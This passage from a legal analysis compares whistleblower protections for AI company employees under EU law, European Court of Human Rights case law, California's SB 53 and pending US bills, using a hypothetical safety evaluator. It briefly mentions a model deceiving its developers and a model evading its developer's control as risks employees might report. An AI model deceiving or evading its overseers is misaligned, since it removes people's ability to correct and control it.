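If she relied on the authorities' failure to act, she would normally have to wait until day 90, more than two months after the launch. An extension could delay this to 160 days after the launch. She might be able to go public sooner if the authorities closed the case early without looking into it, but Article 15 does not clearly allow this.

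On the wording of the directive, she can use the public danger condition on day 0, before the launch, because she has reasonable grounds to believe that the planned breach may put the public in imminent danger. The recitals mention harm to people's physical integrity, so evidence that the model could help attackers disable hospital systems would strengthen her case. A plan to publish the model's weights would also strengthen it. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company will argue that no damage is irreversible, but a patient's death would be irreversible even if the release could be undone.

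She would still be wise to report to the AI Office first. The recitals treat urgency as a reason to go straight to an authority, so the company could argue that she should have taken an urgent danger to the Office instead of a newspaper. That argument would be much weaker if she had already told the Office, given it the launch date and heard nothing useful by 29 January. She would then have one weekend to go public before the launch.

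She would have a weaker case under the condition about poor prospects. She could point out that an authority with three months to respond will probably not stop a launch in three weeks. But the directive's examples involve concealed evidence and collusion, and a court might hesitate to treat ordinary official delay as similar. Fear of retaliation could also satisfy this condition, since her managers would guess who had contacted the authorities, and her case would be stronger if they had already threatened her.

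The necessity test, like British law, supports publishing the memo and the test scores. Publishing the training recipe could expose her to a trade secret claim. She can give the prompts to the AI Office, which can use them, instead of publishing them.

Her position is stronger in several ways than it would be in London, but a German court would apply German law, not just the directive. She should get advice on that law before sending anything to a journalist.

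### Dangers that break no EU rule

The signers complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts. The directive only partly addresses this complaint, because some of the risks that most worry AI researchers may not involve a breach of the law.

- **Models that stay inside the company:** Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise solely from internal use would qualify. A company might use a powerful model for months to automate its own research before selling it. An employee who thought the model was deceiving its developers could not be sure that the AI Act applied.
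- **Broken promises:** a voluntary safety policy is not EU law. If a company quietly lowers a threshold in such a policy, an employee needs to show that this also violates a legal duty.
- **Risks that the law tolerates:** Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, but it does not say how much remaining risk is too much. An employee may think a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is intolerable while the company has done everything the regulator asks.
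- **Broad social harms:** deeper inequality, which was on the signers' list, does not usually result from a breach of any particular rule.
- **Military AI:** the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The rule on acts that defeat a law's purpose could narrow these gaps. The AI Act aims at a high level of protection for health and safety, so an employee could argue that a company defeats this aim if it tests a weakened version of a model and then releases the full one. The argument looks good because the company would be evading a safety duty while appearing to comply with it. It is much weaker against a company that openly follows the rules and launches something its staff still consider dangerous, because accepting it there would let anyone who thought the Act was too lenient claim that obeying it was a breach.

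The test of reasonable belief helps more. An employee who works on an internal model needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act covers it, so she does not have to prove that the Act applies to internal use. While experts disagree about whether it does, she can probably show that she had such grounds. Her protection could shrink once the courts clarify the law.

Article 2 of the Whistleblower Directive also lets member states extend protection to subjects it does not cover. A country could protect disclosures about any danger to health or safety, as Britain does.

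### Comparison with the fourth principle

| | Fourth principle | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promise by a company | Minimum standard for national laws, which no contract can waive |
| People covered | Current and former employees | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, board members and job applicants |
| Subject | Any "risk-related" information | Breaches of listed EU laws and, since August 2026, of the AI Act |
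| Belief in its truth | No stated requirement | Reasonable grounds |
| Motive | No stated requirement | Irrelevant |
| Required first step | An adequate anonymous process, if one exists | A report to an authority, unless there is public danger or such a report has poor prospects |
| Meaning of failure | Not defined | No appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases |
| Urgent danger | No stated exception | Allows immediate publication |
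| Who decides whether she qualified | Not stated | A court, though some countries let an authority certify it |
| Limit on how much to reveal | Nothing "unnecessarily" | What she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach |
| Trade secrets | Included, on Saunders's reading | Included if necessary to reveal the breach |
| Classified information | Not addressed | National secrecy rules still apply |
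| Retaliation | Not defined | Any form, with a long list of examples |
| Burden of proof | Not addressed | On whoever imposed the penalty |
| Remedy | None stated | Full compensation and possible interim relief |

The directive is more precise than the fourth principle on almost every point, but the principle covers many more risks. The two also treat time differently. The directive's three-month period may be reasonable for investigating a fraud, but a company can launch a model, and perhaps its successor, in that time. Whistleblowers in AI cases may therefore rely mostly on the exception for public danger.

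An AI company with staff in Munich already has to follow these rules there. It could offer its San Francisco staff the same terms by contract, but extend them to cover serious dangers as well as breaches of EU law, and set the deadline for an answer before the launch. This would give the company a workable version of the fourth principle, using definitions its European lawyers already know.

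## How the European Court of Human Rights weighs a leak

If the evaluator's company dismissed her and the national courts upheld the dismissal, she could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member countries, including the UK and every EU state. Every member must respect Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, so the same rules apply in London and Munich.

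A judgment formally binds only the country that lost the case, but the court expects other countries' courts to follow its settled case law, and British tribunals have a statutory duty to take it into account. Complaints can be brought only against states, not companies, so the evaluator would have to argue that her country's courts had failed to protect her freedom of expression against her employer.

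### The six criteria

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights set out six criteria for judging whether a country may allow the punishment of someone who leaks confidential information from work:

- **Other channels:** could she have raised the matter effectively with a superior or another competent body? The public is a last resort, for when this is "clearly impracticable".
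- **Public interest:** how much does it matter that the public should know?
- **Authenticity:** is the information genuine, and did she check it as carefully as circumstances allowed?
- **Harm:** how much damage did the leak do to the employer?
- **Good faith:** did she act for the public's benefit, or out of a grudge or for money?
- **Severity of the sanction:** how harsh was the penalty, and would it frighten others into silence?

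The criteria have no fixed order or ranking. The court examines each one, then considers them together to decide whether the punishment was "necessary in a democratic society".

### Guja and Heinisch

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In 2002 the deputy speaker of parliament wrote to the Prosecutor General on behalf of four police officers under investigation for mistreating and unlawfully detaining suspects. He asked whether the deputy prosecutor was "fighting crime or the police". Prosecutors later dropped the case against the officers. In January 2003 Guja gave a newspaper the deputy speaker's letter and a second one, which showed that one of the officers had returned to his post after a conviction for offences that included extracting a confession by violence. The office dismissed Guja that March.

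The court ruled unanimously for Guja. Moldova had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing at work, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letter for about six months and appeared to have given in to the pressure. The letters were genuine, and Guja had no personal motive. The court accepted that the leak could damage public confidence in the prosecutors, but thought it more important for people to know about political interference. It awarded him €10,000 in damages and €8,413 in costs. *Whistle-blowing*, the court registry's summary of the case law, reports that his employer dismissed him again after the judgment and that he won a second case in 2018.

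*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) extended the criteria to a company. Brigitte Heinisch was a geriatric nurse at a Berlin home run by Vivantes, a company majority-owned by the state of Berlin. In 2002 and 2003, inspectors found serious shortcomings in care there and blamed a staff shortage. Heinisch and her colleagues complained to managers repeatedly for almost two years. Her lawyer then gave the company 13 days to respond, and it rejected her accusations. In December 2004 he filed a criminal complaint for fraud, arguing that Vivantes was charging for care it did not provide. Prosecutors dropped the case within a month. In January, Vivantes gave Heinisch notice because of her repeated illness. In February, after learning of the complaint from a leaflet she had sent to the home, it dismissed her without notice.

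A Berlin labour court sided with Heinisch, but an appeal court called her complaint frivolous. The Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed with the appeal court, reasoning that the inspectors had criticised the same problems and that someone who reports in good faith cannot be expected to predict whether prosecutors will bring charges. It also helped her that she had gone to the prosecutors before going public. The court awarded her €10,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. It refused her claim for about €150,000 more in lost earnings and pension rights because the earlier notice would have ended her job anyway.

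This case helps people who leak to the press less than it might seem. The court was mainly judging a complaint to prosecutors, and it gave weight to the fact that a public authority owned most of the company.

### Halet and conduct that breaks no law

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In May 2012 a television programme exposed very favourable but legal tax agreements between Luxembourg and multinational companies, using documents that a former colleague of his had copied. Halet offered the programme's journalist more documents, and later that year gave him 14 corporate tax returns and two covering letters.

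PwC dismissed Halet. In a settlement, it limited its claim to one euro but obtained the right to register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. Luxembourg's courts treated the former colleague as a whistleblower but convicted Halet, eventually fining him €1,000. The courts accepted that he had acted in good faith, but found that his documents added nothing "essential, new and previously unknown" to the debate, so the harm to PwC outweighed the documents' value.

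A seven-judge chamber of the court ruled against Halet in 2021. The ruling alarmed experts on whistleblowing and media freedom, according to *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection* (Voorhoof, 2023). The court's Grand Chamber then found for Halet by 12 votes to five in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). It awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 of the approximately €77,000 he had claimed for legal costs.

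The majority used the case to refine the criteria. They divided information of public interest into three grades, in descending order of weight:

1. unlawful conduct,
2. conduct that is legal but "reprehensible",
3. matters that spark a debate about whether they harm the public interest.

The court had protected disclosures about legal conduct before, so only the lowest grade was new. The majority described that grade in terms of how public authorities function, but added that information of public interest can also concern private companies. They also rejected the Luxembourg court's requirement that the information be new, because people may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts.

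The majority held that someone who wants to expose an employer's normal and lawful business may go directly to an outside recipient, including the media where necessary. Halet's managers could hardly have been expected to stop the firm's normal business. A court must now count all the damage a leak does, including damage to third parties and the public. In Halet's case, this meant harm to the reputations of PwC's clients, the theft of data and the breach of professional secrecy.

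Four of the five dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion. They agreed with most of the refinements but thought the new lowest grade of public interest was so vague that almost anything could qualify, even a political leader's health. They argued that this would undermine professional secrecy. In their view, a doctor who leaks a patient's medical details should still face punishment, even though a journalist may sometimes publish them. They also thought the new grade was unnecessary, because the court could simply have called the conduct Halet revealed reprehensible. The fifth, Judge Kjølbro, objected to the same grade in a short statement.

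The four judges also found the result surprising. The majority had criticised the Luxembourg court for overlooking several kinds of harm, but when it counted those harms itself, it decided that the leak was justified after all. The majority could reply that it had also given the public interest more weight, since it thought the returns of well-known companies helped ordinary taxpayers to understand the subject. But the majority barely explained how it had weighed the harms against the public interest, and a future whistleblower would find it hard to apply its reasoning to her own case.

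### The evaluator's memo and the training recipe

Suppose the evaluator reports to her company and to an authority on the day her managers overrule her. By day 18, three days before the launch, she has no useful answer and goes to a newspaper. The company dismisses her without notice. Her chances of winning at the Court would depend on what she gave the newspaper.

| Criterion | Memo recording the managers' decision | Training recipe |
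|---|---|---|
| Other channels | She tried two, and neither acted in time | An authority could have received it in confidence |
| Public interest | Strong: managers knew of the danger and went ahead | Weak: it shows how to build the model |
| Authenticity | Genuine, and she ran the tests behind it | Genuine, but this helps her little |
| Harm | Embarrassment and perhaps lost sales | Loss of trade secrets, perhaps a supplier's too, and help for anyone building a similar model |
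| Good faith | Likely, if nobody paid her | Open to doubt, as the public gains so little |
| Severity of the sanction | Dismissal without notice looks excessive | Dismissal looks proportionate |

**Other channels.** The company would point out that Heinisch complained for almost two years, while the evaluator waited only 18 days. The evaluator would answer that the court asks whether further complaints would have been effective, and after the launch they would have been too late. She could also cite *Halet* to argue that she didn't need to report internally at all, because launching models is her employer's normal business. That argument is riskier, because a board can stop one dangerous launch without giving up its business, and because in 2010 the court rejected a complaint from an energy company's employee who had skipped the internal channel without a convincing explanation. None of this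 would justify publishing the recipe, which she could have shown to any authority that needed to see it.

**Public interest.** In Munich, the memo might reveal a breach of the EU's AI Act, which would put it in the highest grade. In London, it would more likely show legal but reprehensible conduct, which can still carry great weight. The recipe fits none of the grades unless part of it reveals misconduct, such as the company deliberately training the model on stolen data, and she could report that without publishing the rest.

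**Authenticity.** The memo's importance depends on the test results behind it. In a case from Liechtenstein, a doctor lost after accusing a colleague of euthanasia in good faith but without checking the claim properly. The evaluator should therefore ask a colleague to repeat her tests, if there is time.

**Harm.** PwC had a difficult year after the leaks, but its turnover then grew, and the court found no proof of longer-term damage. The evaluator's company would probably struggle to show that a leaked memo had hurt it more than the leaks hurt PwC. Leaking the recipe could cause lasting commercial harm. Since *Halet*, the court would also count any danger to the public from people who used the recipe to build a model with the same hacking skills.

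**Good faith.** The company might say that she resented her managers for overruling her. Mixed motives don't necessarily defeat a claim. Heinisch won even though the court was willing to assume that she also wanted better working conditions for herself. Selling the information would be a greater risk to her case. A British prison officer who had sold information to a journalist lost his case in 2021.

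**Severity of the sanction.** The European Court of Human Rights treats dismissal without notice as the harshest penalty in labour law. In 2024 it considered the case of a senior researcher whom a private chemical factory in Armenia had dismissed without notice for giving a journalist sensitive information. It found that Armenia had violated the researcher's rights, but did not decide whether this was whistleblowing. The same year it upheld a fine on a Hungarian actor who had revealed the terms of his contract despite a confidentiality clause. The evaluator's memo is closer to the researcher's case, while the recipe is closer to the actor's because it exposes no wrongdoing. Even so, a long prison sentence for publishing the recipe might be disproportionate.

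She would probably win over the memo and lose over the recipe.

### A balancing test compared with a fixed trigger

Under the fourth principle, whether an employee may publish depends only on whether other processes have failed. Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive also lists specific conditions, while the British requirement that a public disclosure be reasonable is closer to the European Court of Human Rights' approach.

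A balancing test handles urgency better, because a court can give little weight to a channel that is too slow to help. The court also doesn't have to define when a channel has "failed". If the company considered the evaluator's concern and refused to change its plans, the court would ask whether another complaint had any real prospect of success.

The court can also consider how much is at stake, and would demand a much stronger reason for publishing the recipe than for publishing the memo. The fourth principle, once a process has failed, protects publication about a minor risk as fully as publication about a catastrophic one. Because the court considers the penalty separately, it can also find that someone went too far and still protect her from a ruinous penalty. The fourth principle has no such middle course, because its protection depends only on whether the company has promised not to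 retaliate.

This weighing leaves people uncertain, when they decide whether to leak, if the Court will protect them. Halet handed over his documents in 2012 and learned only in 2023 that he had been entitled to do so, after the Luxembourg courts and the first Strasbourg panel had ruled against him. Heinisch won, lost and won again on the same facts, and waited more than six years after her dismissal for the final answer. Damages of €10,000 or €15,000 are also small compared with the roughly $700,000 that dismissal could cost an evaluator on American pay.

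Two organisations that intervened in *Halet* drew attention to this problem. Media Defence, which supports journalists, warned that any uncertainty about legal protection deters people from speaking up. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German group, objected that a novelty test would mean judging a leak in hindsight instead of from the whistleblower's position at the time. But it thought the six criteria had given whistleblowers some legal certainty over the years. That seems right for clear cases. A person who has reported internally, checked her facts and taken no money can be fairly confident about leaking proof of a crime. The evaluator's case is harder to predict, because her company may have broken no law and the judges would have to assess a danger they don't understand well.

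A fixed trigger could spare the evaluator much of this uncertainty if it set a deadline before the launch and listed the documents she could publish, which the letter's trigger does not do. A company could promise not to retaliate when those conditions are met and accept a balancing test for everything else. The evaluator could then release the memo on day 19 knowing that the promise protected her, and would face a court's judgment only if she published more.

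## Public disclosure under US law and in pending bills

Most of the right-to-warn signers had worked for OpenAI in California, where an employee who gives a confidential memo to a newspaper has almost no legal protection. US law protects some confidential reports, mostly those made to managers or officials about breaches of the law, but it has no general equivalent of the British and EU rules on going public.

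### The patchwork for private employees

Most American employees work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, including railways, food production and workplace safety, but not yet for AI.

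Courts in many states also let people sue if their dismissal violated a clearly established public policy, such as the enforcement of safety laws. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed.

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing law for staff at the leading AI companies. It covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a breach of federal, state or local law. They may take it to a government agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They don't have to report it to the company first. The law does not cover contractors or disclosures to the press.

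Section 1102.5 also has the gap that the signers complained about, because it doesn't protect warnings about lawful dangers.

### Immunity for trade secrets

A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret. Outside court proceedings, the disclosure must meet three conditions:

- The employee makes it in confidence.
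- The recipient is a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer.
- Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Giving a trade secret to a journalist fails the first two conditions. Telling an official about a lawful danger, however serious, fails the third. These limits matter little for a memo about a launch decision, which probably isn't a trade secret, but they could matter for the technical evidence an official needs to check a warning. The immunity also doesn't stop a company from dismissing the employee.

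### What SB 53 added in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It helps whistleblowers and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

SB 53 creates new legal duties, and any employee can report a breach of them under section 1102.5. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Smaller frontier developers, as well as large ones, must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

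California's SB 53 makes it a breach of the law for a company to ignore its published framework, so an employee can report this to the authorities. In the EU, she would have to show that the company had also violated some other duty. SB 53 might also help the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, whose company misdescribed its test results, if the results concerned a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

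The act also protects warnings about some lawful dangers, under a new section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. This protection is much narrower.

#### Who may report, and what

Section 1107.1 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks that this could include everyone with information-security duties or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The section doesn't cover contractors, though AI companies often rely on them for safety testing.

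The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

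- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight,
- evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that nobody can calculate a new technology's likely death toll so precisely, and that people who are unsure will stay silent. A risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, and a model likely to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not either.

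#### Where the report may go

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, is not a permitted recipient of employees' warnings. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

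The act exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The act does not explicitly protect publication, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also run an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the employee who reported monthly updates and its board quarterly ones. This is close to part of what the right-to-warn signers requested. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the act with requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights. But the process doesn't have to reach a regulator or an independent expert body, and nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify the employee. Monthly updates would be too slow for the evaluator, whose company plans to launch its model in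 three weeks.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask the court to stop it. Once she shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, the company has to justify that treatment. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

#### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of the bill covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to safety staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had raised concerns about bad publicity and the exposure of proprietary information. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.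 The legislature withheld his communications, so it is unclear who asked for which changes.

The newspaper was right that the amendments excluded many potential whistleblowers, but it seems to have overstated another restriction. It reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe and violations of law, employees could report a safety problem only after someone had been hurt. The section uses "critical safety incidents", most of which require actual harm, to define which employees it covers. Those employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger lies entirely in the future.

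Some changes also helped whistleblowers. An earlier draft that LawAI analysed set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. It banned company rules and policies against whistleblowing but didn't mention contracts. The final text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lists contracts too, so a company can't use an individually negotiated NDA to get round the ban.

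### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Both states already had broader whistleblower laws. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but the state relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of deaths. Illinois uses a similar test for employees who act in good faith. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only exception among states that generally protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois seems to be another.

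| | California, section 1102.5 | California, SB 53 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees and some contractors, current or former | Employees |
| Lawful dangers | Not covered | Catastrophic risks only | Any substantial and specific danger | Any substantial and specific danger |
| Outside recipients | Government agencies and official inquiries | Attorney general or a federal authority | Public bodies, normally after an effort to tell the employer | Government agencies and official proceedings |
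| Disclosure to the press | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The evaluator in San Francisco

If the evaluator worked in San Francisco, SB 53 would probably count her as a covered employee, because assessing dangerous capabilities is her job. But she found that the model helps a person of modest skill break into computer networks, and the act covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI concludes that a human-directed attack falls outside the definition, whatever its scale. She would have to show that the model could carry out most of a very destructive attack by itself.

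Otherwise she needs to find a breach of the law. If her company hasn't built safeguards that its published framework requires, she can tell the attorney general and rely on section 1102.5. If the framework lets managers accept the risk, as they did in her case, she may have no breach to report.

In New York, she could report the same finding to a public body as a substantial and specific danger. These laws would not protect her in any of the three states if she gave the memo to a newspaper. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaching her NDA, and she would have to hope that a court found these actions contrary to public policy.

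### Whether protecting publication would be unprecedented

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), want Congress to protect some disclosures to the public. Several American laws already protect people who speak to the press, so Gitau and colleagues concede too much when they say that letting employees make such disclosures directly would be "unprecedented in the US".

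Federal employees have the strongest protection. Robert MacLean was an air marshal, an armed officer who guarded passenger flights. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed marshals on a possible hijacking plot, then a few days later cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas. MacLean understood that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. The agency reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story. In 2006, after identifying him as the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information.

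The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" that a federal employee reasonably believes reveals a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not cover public disclosures that reveal classified information or are "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that "law" here means a statute. Only agency regulations had prohibited MacLean's disclosure, so he was eligible for protection.

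MacLean had tried other channels first, but the act did not require him to. In that respect, it protects going public more broadly than the British or EU rules, which normally require an earlier report or special circumstances. The act's protection would be less useful for information about AI companies. A government scientist who tested a company's model and found it dangerous would still have to comply with the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

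Some private employees have rights too:

- **Workplace safety:** in *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that the Occupational Safety and Health Act protected a worker who had spoken to a newspaper about conditions at work.
- **Working conditions:** the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, and they may take their case to the press.
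- **Free speech:** a Connecticut statute extends First Amendment protection to employees of private companies, provided that what they say doesn't substantially interfere with their work or their working relationship with the employer.

None of these would clearly protect the evaluator. The first concerns dangers to workers. The second excludes supervisors and usually doesn't cover complaints that concern only the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the patients and not for their own working conditions. A group of AI researchers could probably tell a reporter that they were working 80-hour weeks to finish safety tests, but might lose their protection if they also revealed the test results. In Connecticut, a company would argue that leaking a confidential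 memo had destroyed the working relationship.

Other courts have refused to protect disclosures to the press. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud to managers, federal agencies or Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Act did not protect two auditors who had spoken to a newspaper, because the Act does not list the press as a protected recipient.

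A narrower version of Gitau and colleagues' claim seems right. No US statute appears to give private employees an express, conditional right to publish confidential information about dangers to the public. But the principle that an employee may warn the public directly is decades old in American law, and Congress would mainly extend it to people it doesn't yet cover.

### The bills in Congress

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

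Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Sen. Chris Coons's office, presents the bill as a response to severance agreements and NDAs that discourage staff from going to the federal government.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report breaches of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to managers with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general and any member of Congress, among others. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double back pay and damages. Companies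 could not use an NDA or an arbitration clause to remove these rights.

The bill would be a large improvement on SB 53 for the evaluator, because she would not have to predict more than 50 casualties or show that the model acts alone. But a breach of SB 53 would not count as a breach of federal law, and researchers at outside testing organisations would often not be covered. The bill does not mention disclosure to the public, and after *Tides v. Boeing* a court would probably treat its list of recipients as complete.

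#### The defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Lawmakers usually finish the bill near the end of the year, and they drop many proposed amendments during negotiations.

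#### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act began as a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft contained its own whistleblower protections. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

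In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they had developed as part of the same framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower provision. It says the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

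This could remove some of the state-law breaches that Californian employees can now report. The loss might be limited because the bill preserves generally applicable laws, and section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. An employee could use section 1102.5 to report a violation of the FRONTIER Act. Section 1107.1 is less certain to survive. It protects employees and imposes no duty to publish, but a company might argue that the section's internal reporting process is catastrophic-risk regulation, which the bill reserves for the federal government.

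The bill would also fix a weakness in SB 53 by letting the secretary of commerce act on a warning. The secretary could suspend the release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The definition of such a risk includes help with cyber weapons that is not otherwise publicly available, so the evaluator's finding might qualify if the potential damage were large enough. But she would need another law to protect her job if she reported it.

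#### Progress by autumn 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the end of September 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. No AI bill approved by a committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while the White House favoured voluntary commitments.

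### The AIWI and CARMA amendment

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues proposed adding a right of public disclosure to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee would qualify through any one of three gateways:

- **Failed report:** she has reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- **Urgent danger:** she has reasonable grounds to think that people's health or safety is in serious and immediate danger.
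- **No safe or useful channel:** she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Disclosures involving classified information would not qualify. Gitau and colleagues argue that without such a rule, an employee must either keep using official channels that don't work or lose all protection. They also present the rule as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely if their staff could alert the public when a risk arose. This second argument is weaker because a public warning may come too late to prevent harm, and somebody still needs the power to act on it.

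Gitau and colleagues object that the words "appropriately respond" in the bill are vague. The same objection applies to the first gateway, since "adequate action" and "a reasonable period" are hardly clearer. The vagueness would do less harm here, because it would affect only one of three routes to public disclosure and would not affect confidential reports. Congress could reduce the harm further by setting a deadline that expires before any planned launch.

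Trade secrets are a bigger problem. The bill would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against a protected whistleblower, but it doesn't mention trade secret claims, and the federal immunity doesn't cover publication. A court might treat the company's own lawsuit as retaliation, but that wouldn't protect the whistleblower from a supplier's lawsuit or a criminal charge. Congress would have to extend the immunity as well, or state that the new right doesn't cover trade secrets.

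The amendment would protect the evaluator much as British law does, but more clearly in an emergency. She could follow the same timetable as in London and release the memo on day 18 if nobody had acted. If she reasonably believed that the launch would put hospitals in immediate danger, she could go public without waiting.

### LawAI's designated recipient

LawAI suggests that if companies fear for their trade secrets, Congress could protect people who warn of dangers that break no law only if they report to a designated government office or hotline that can handle the information securely. LawAI worries that an overly broad law would help companies obtain rivals' secrets by poaching their staff. It saw the natural choice of office as whichever agency collected safety information from frontier developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

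| | Fourth principle | AIWI and CARMA amendment | LawAI's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promise by a company | Federal right, if enacted | Federal right, if enacted |
| Recipient | The public | The public | A secure government office |
| Required first step | An adequate anonymous process, if one exists | An internal or external report, unless there is urgent danger or no safe or useful channel | None |
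| If the recipient does nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | No protection for going further |
| Danger | Any "risk-related" concern | Substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal AI-related law | Substantial and specific danger |
| Limit on how much to reveal | Nothing "unnecessarily" | None stated | Little needed, as the office keeps it secret |
| Trade secrets | Included, on Saunders's reading | Not addressed | The office can receive them |
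| Classified information | Not addressed | Excluded | Depends on the office's clearance |

A designated office would be a better recipient than a newspaper for most of the evaluator's evidence, especially the prompts. Congress would still have to widen the trade secret immunity to cover reports of dangers that break no law. Otherwise, the company might sue her for reporting to that office.

The drawback is that she would have to rely on one recipient. If the office lacked staff, took months to reply or came under political pressure to leave the industry alone, she would have no protected way to tell anyone else. The signers wanted the fourth principle for this situation. It can arise even when an official channel exists, as it did for MacLean, who went to the inspector general's office before he spoke to the press.

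The two proposals would work better together than separately. Congress could name a secure office as the normal recipient of warnings, give it a deadline shorter than the time left before a launch, and protect publication of the basic warning if the office missed that deadline. The FRONTIER Act's proposed under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would receive incident reports from the companies, would be an obvious choice. The evaluator could then send her prompts to the under secretary on day 0 and give the newspaper her memo only if nobody answered in time.

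## The objection that it exposes trade secrets

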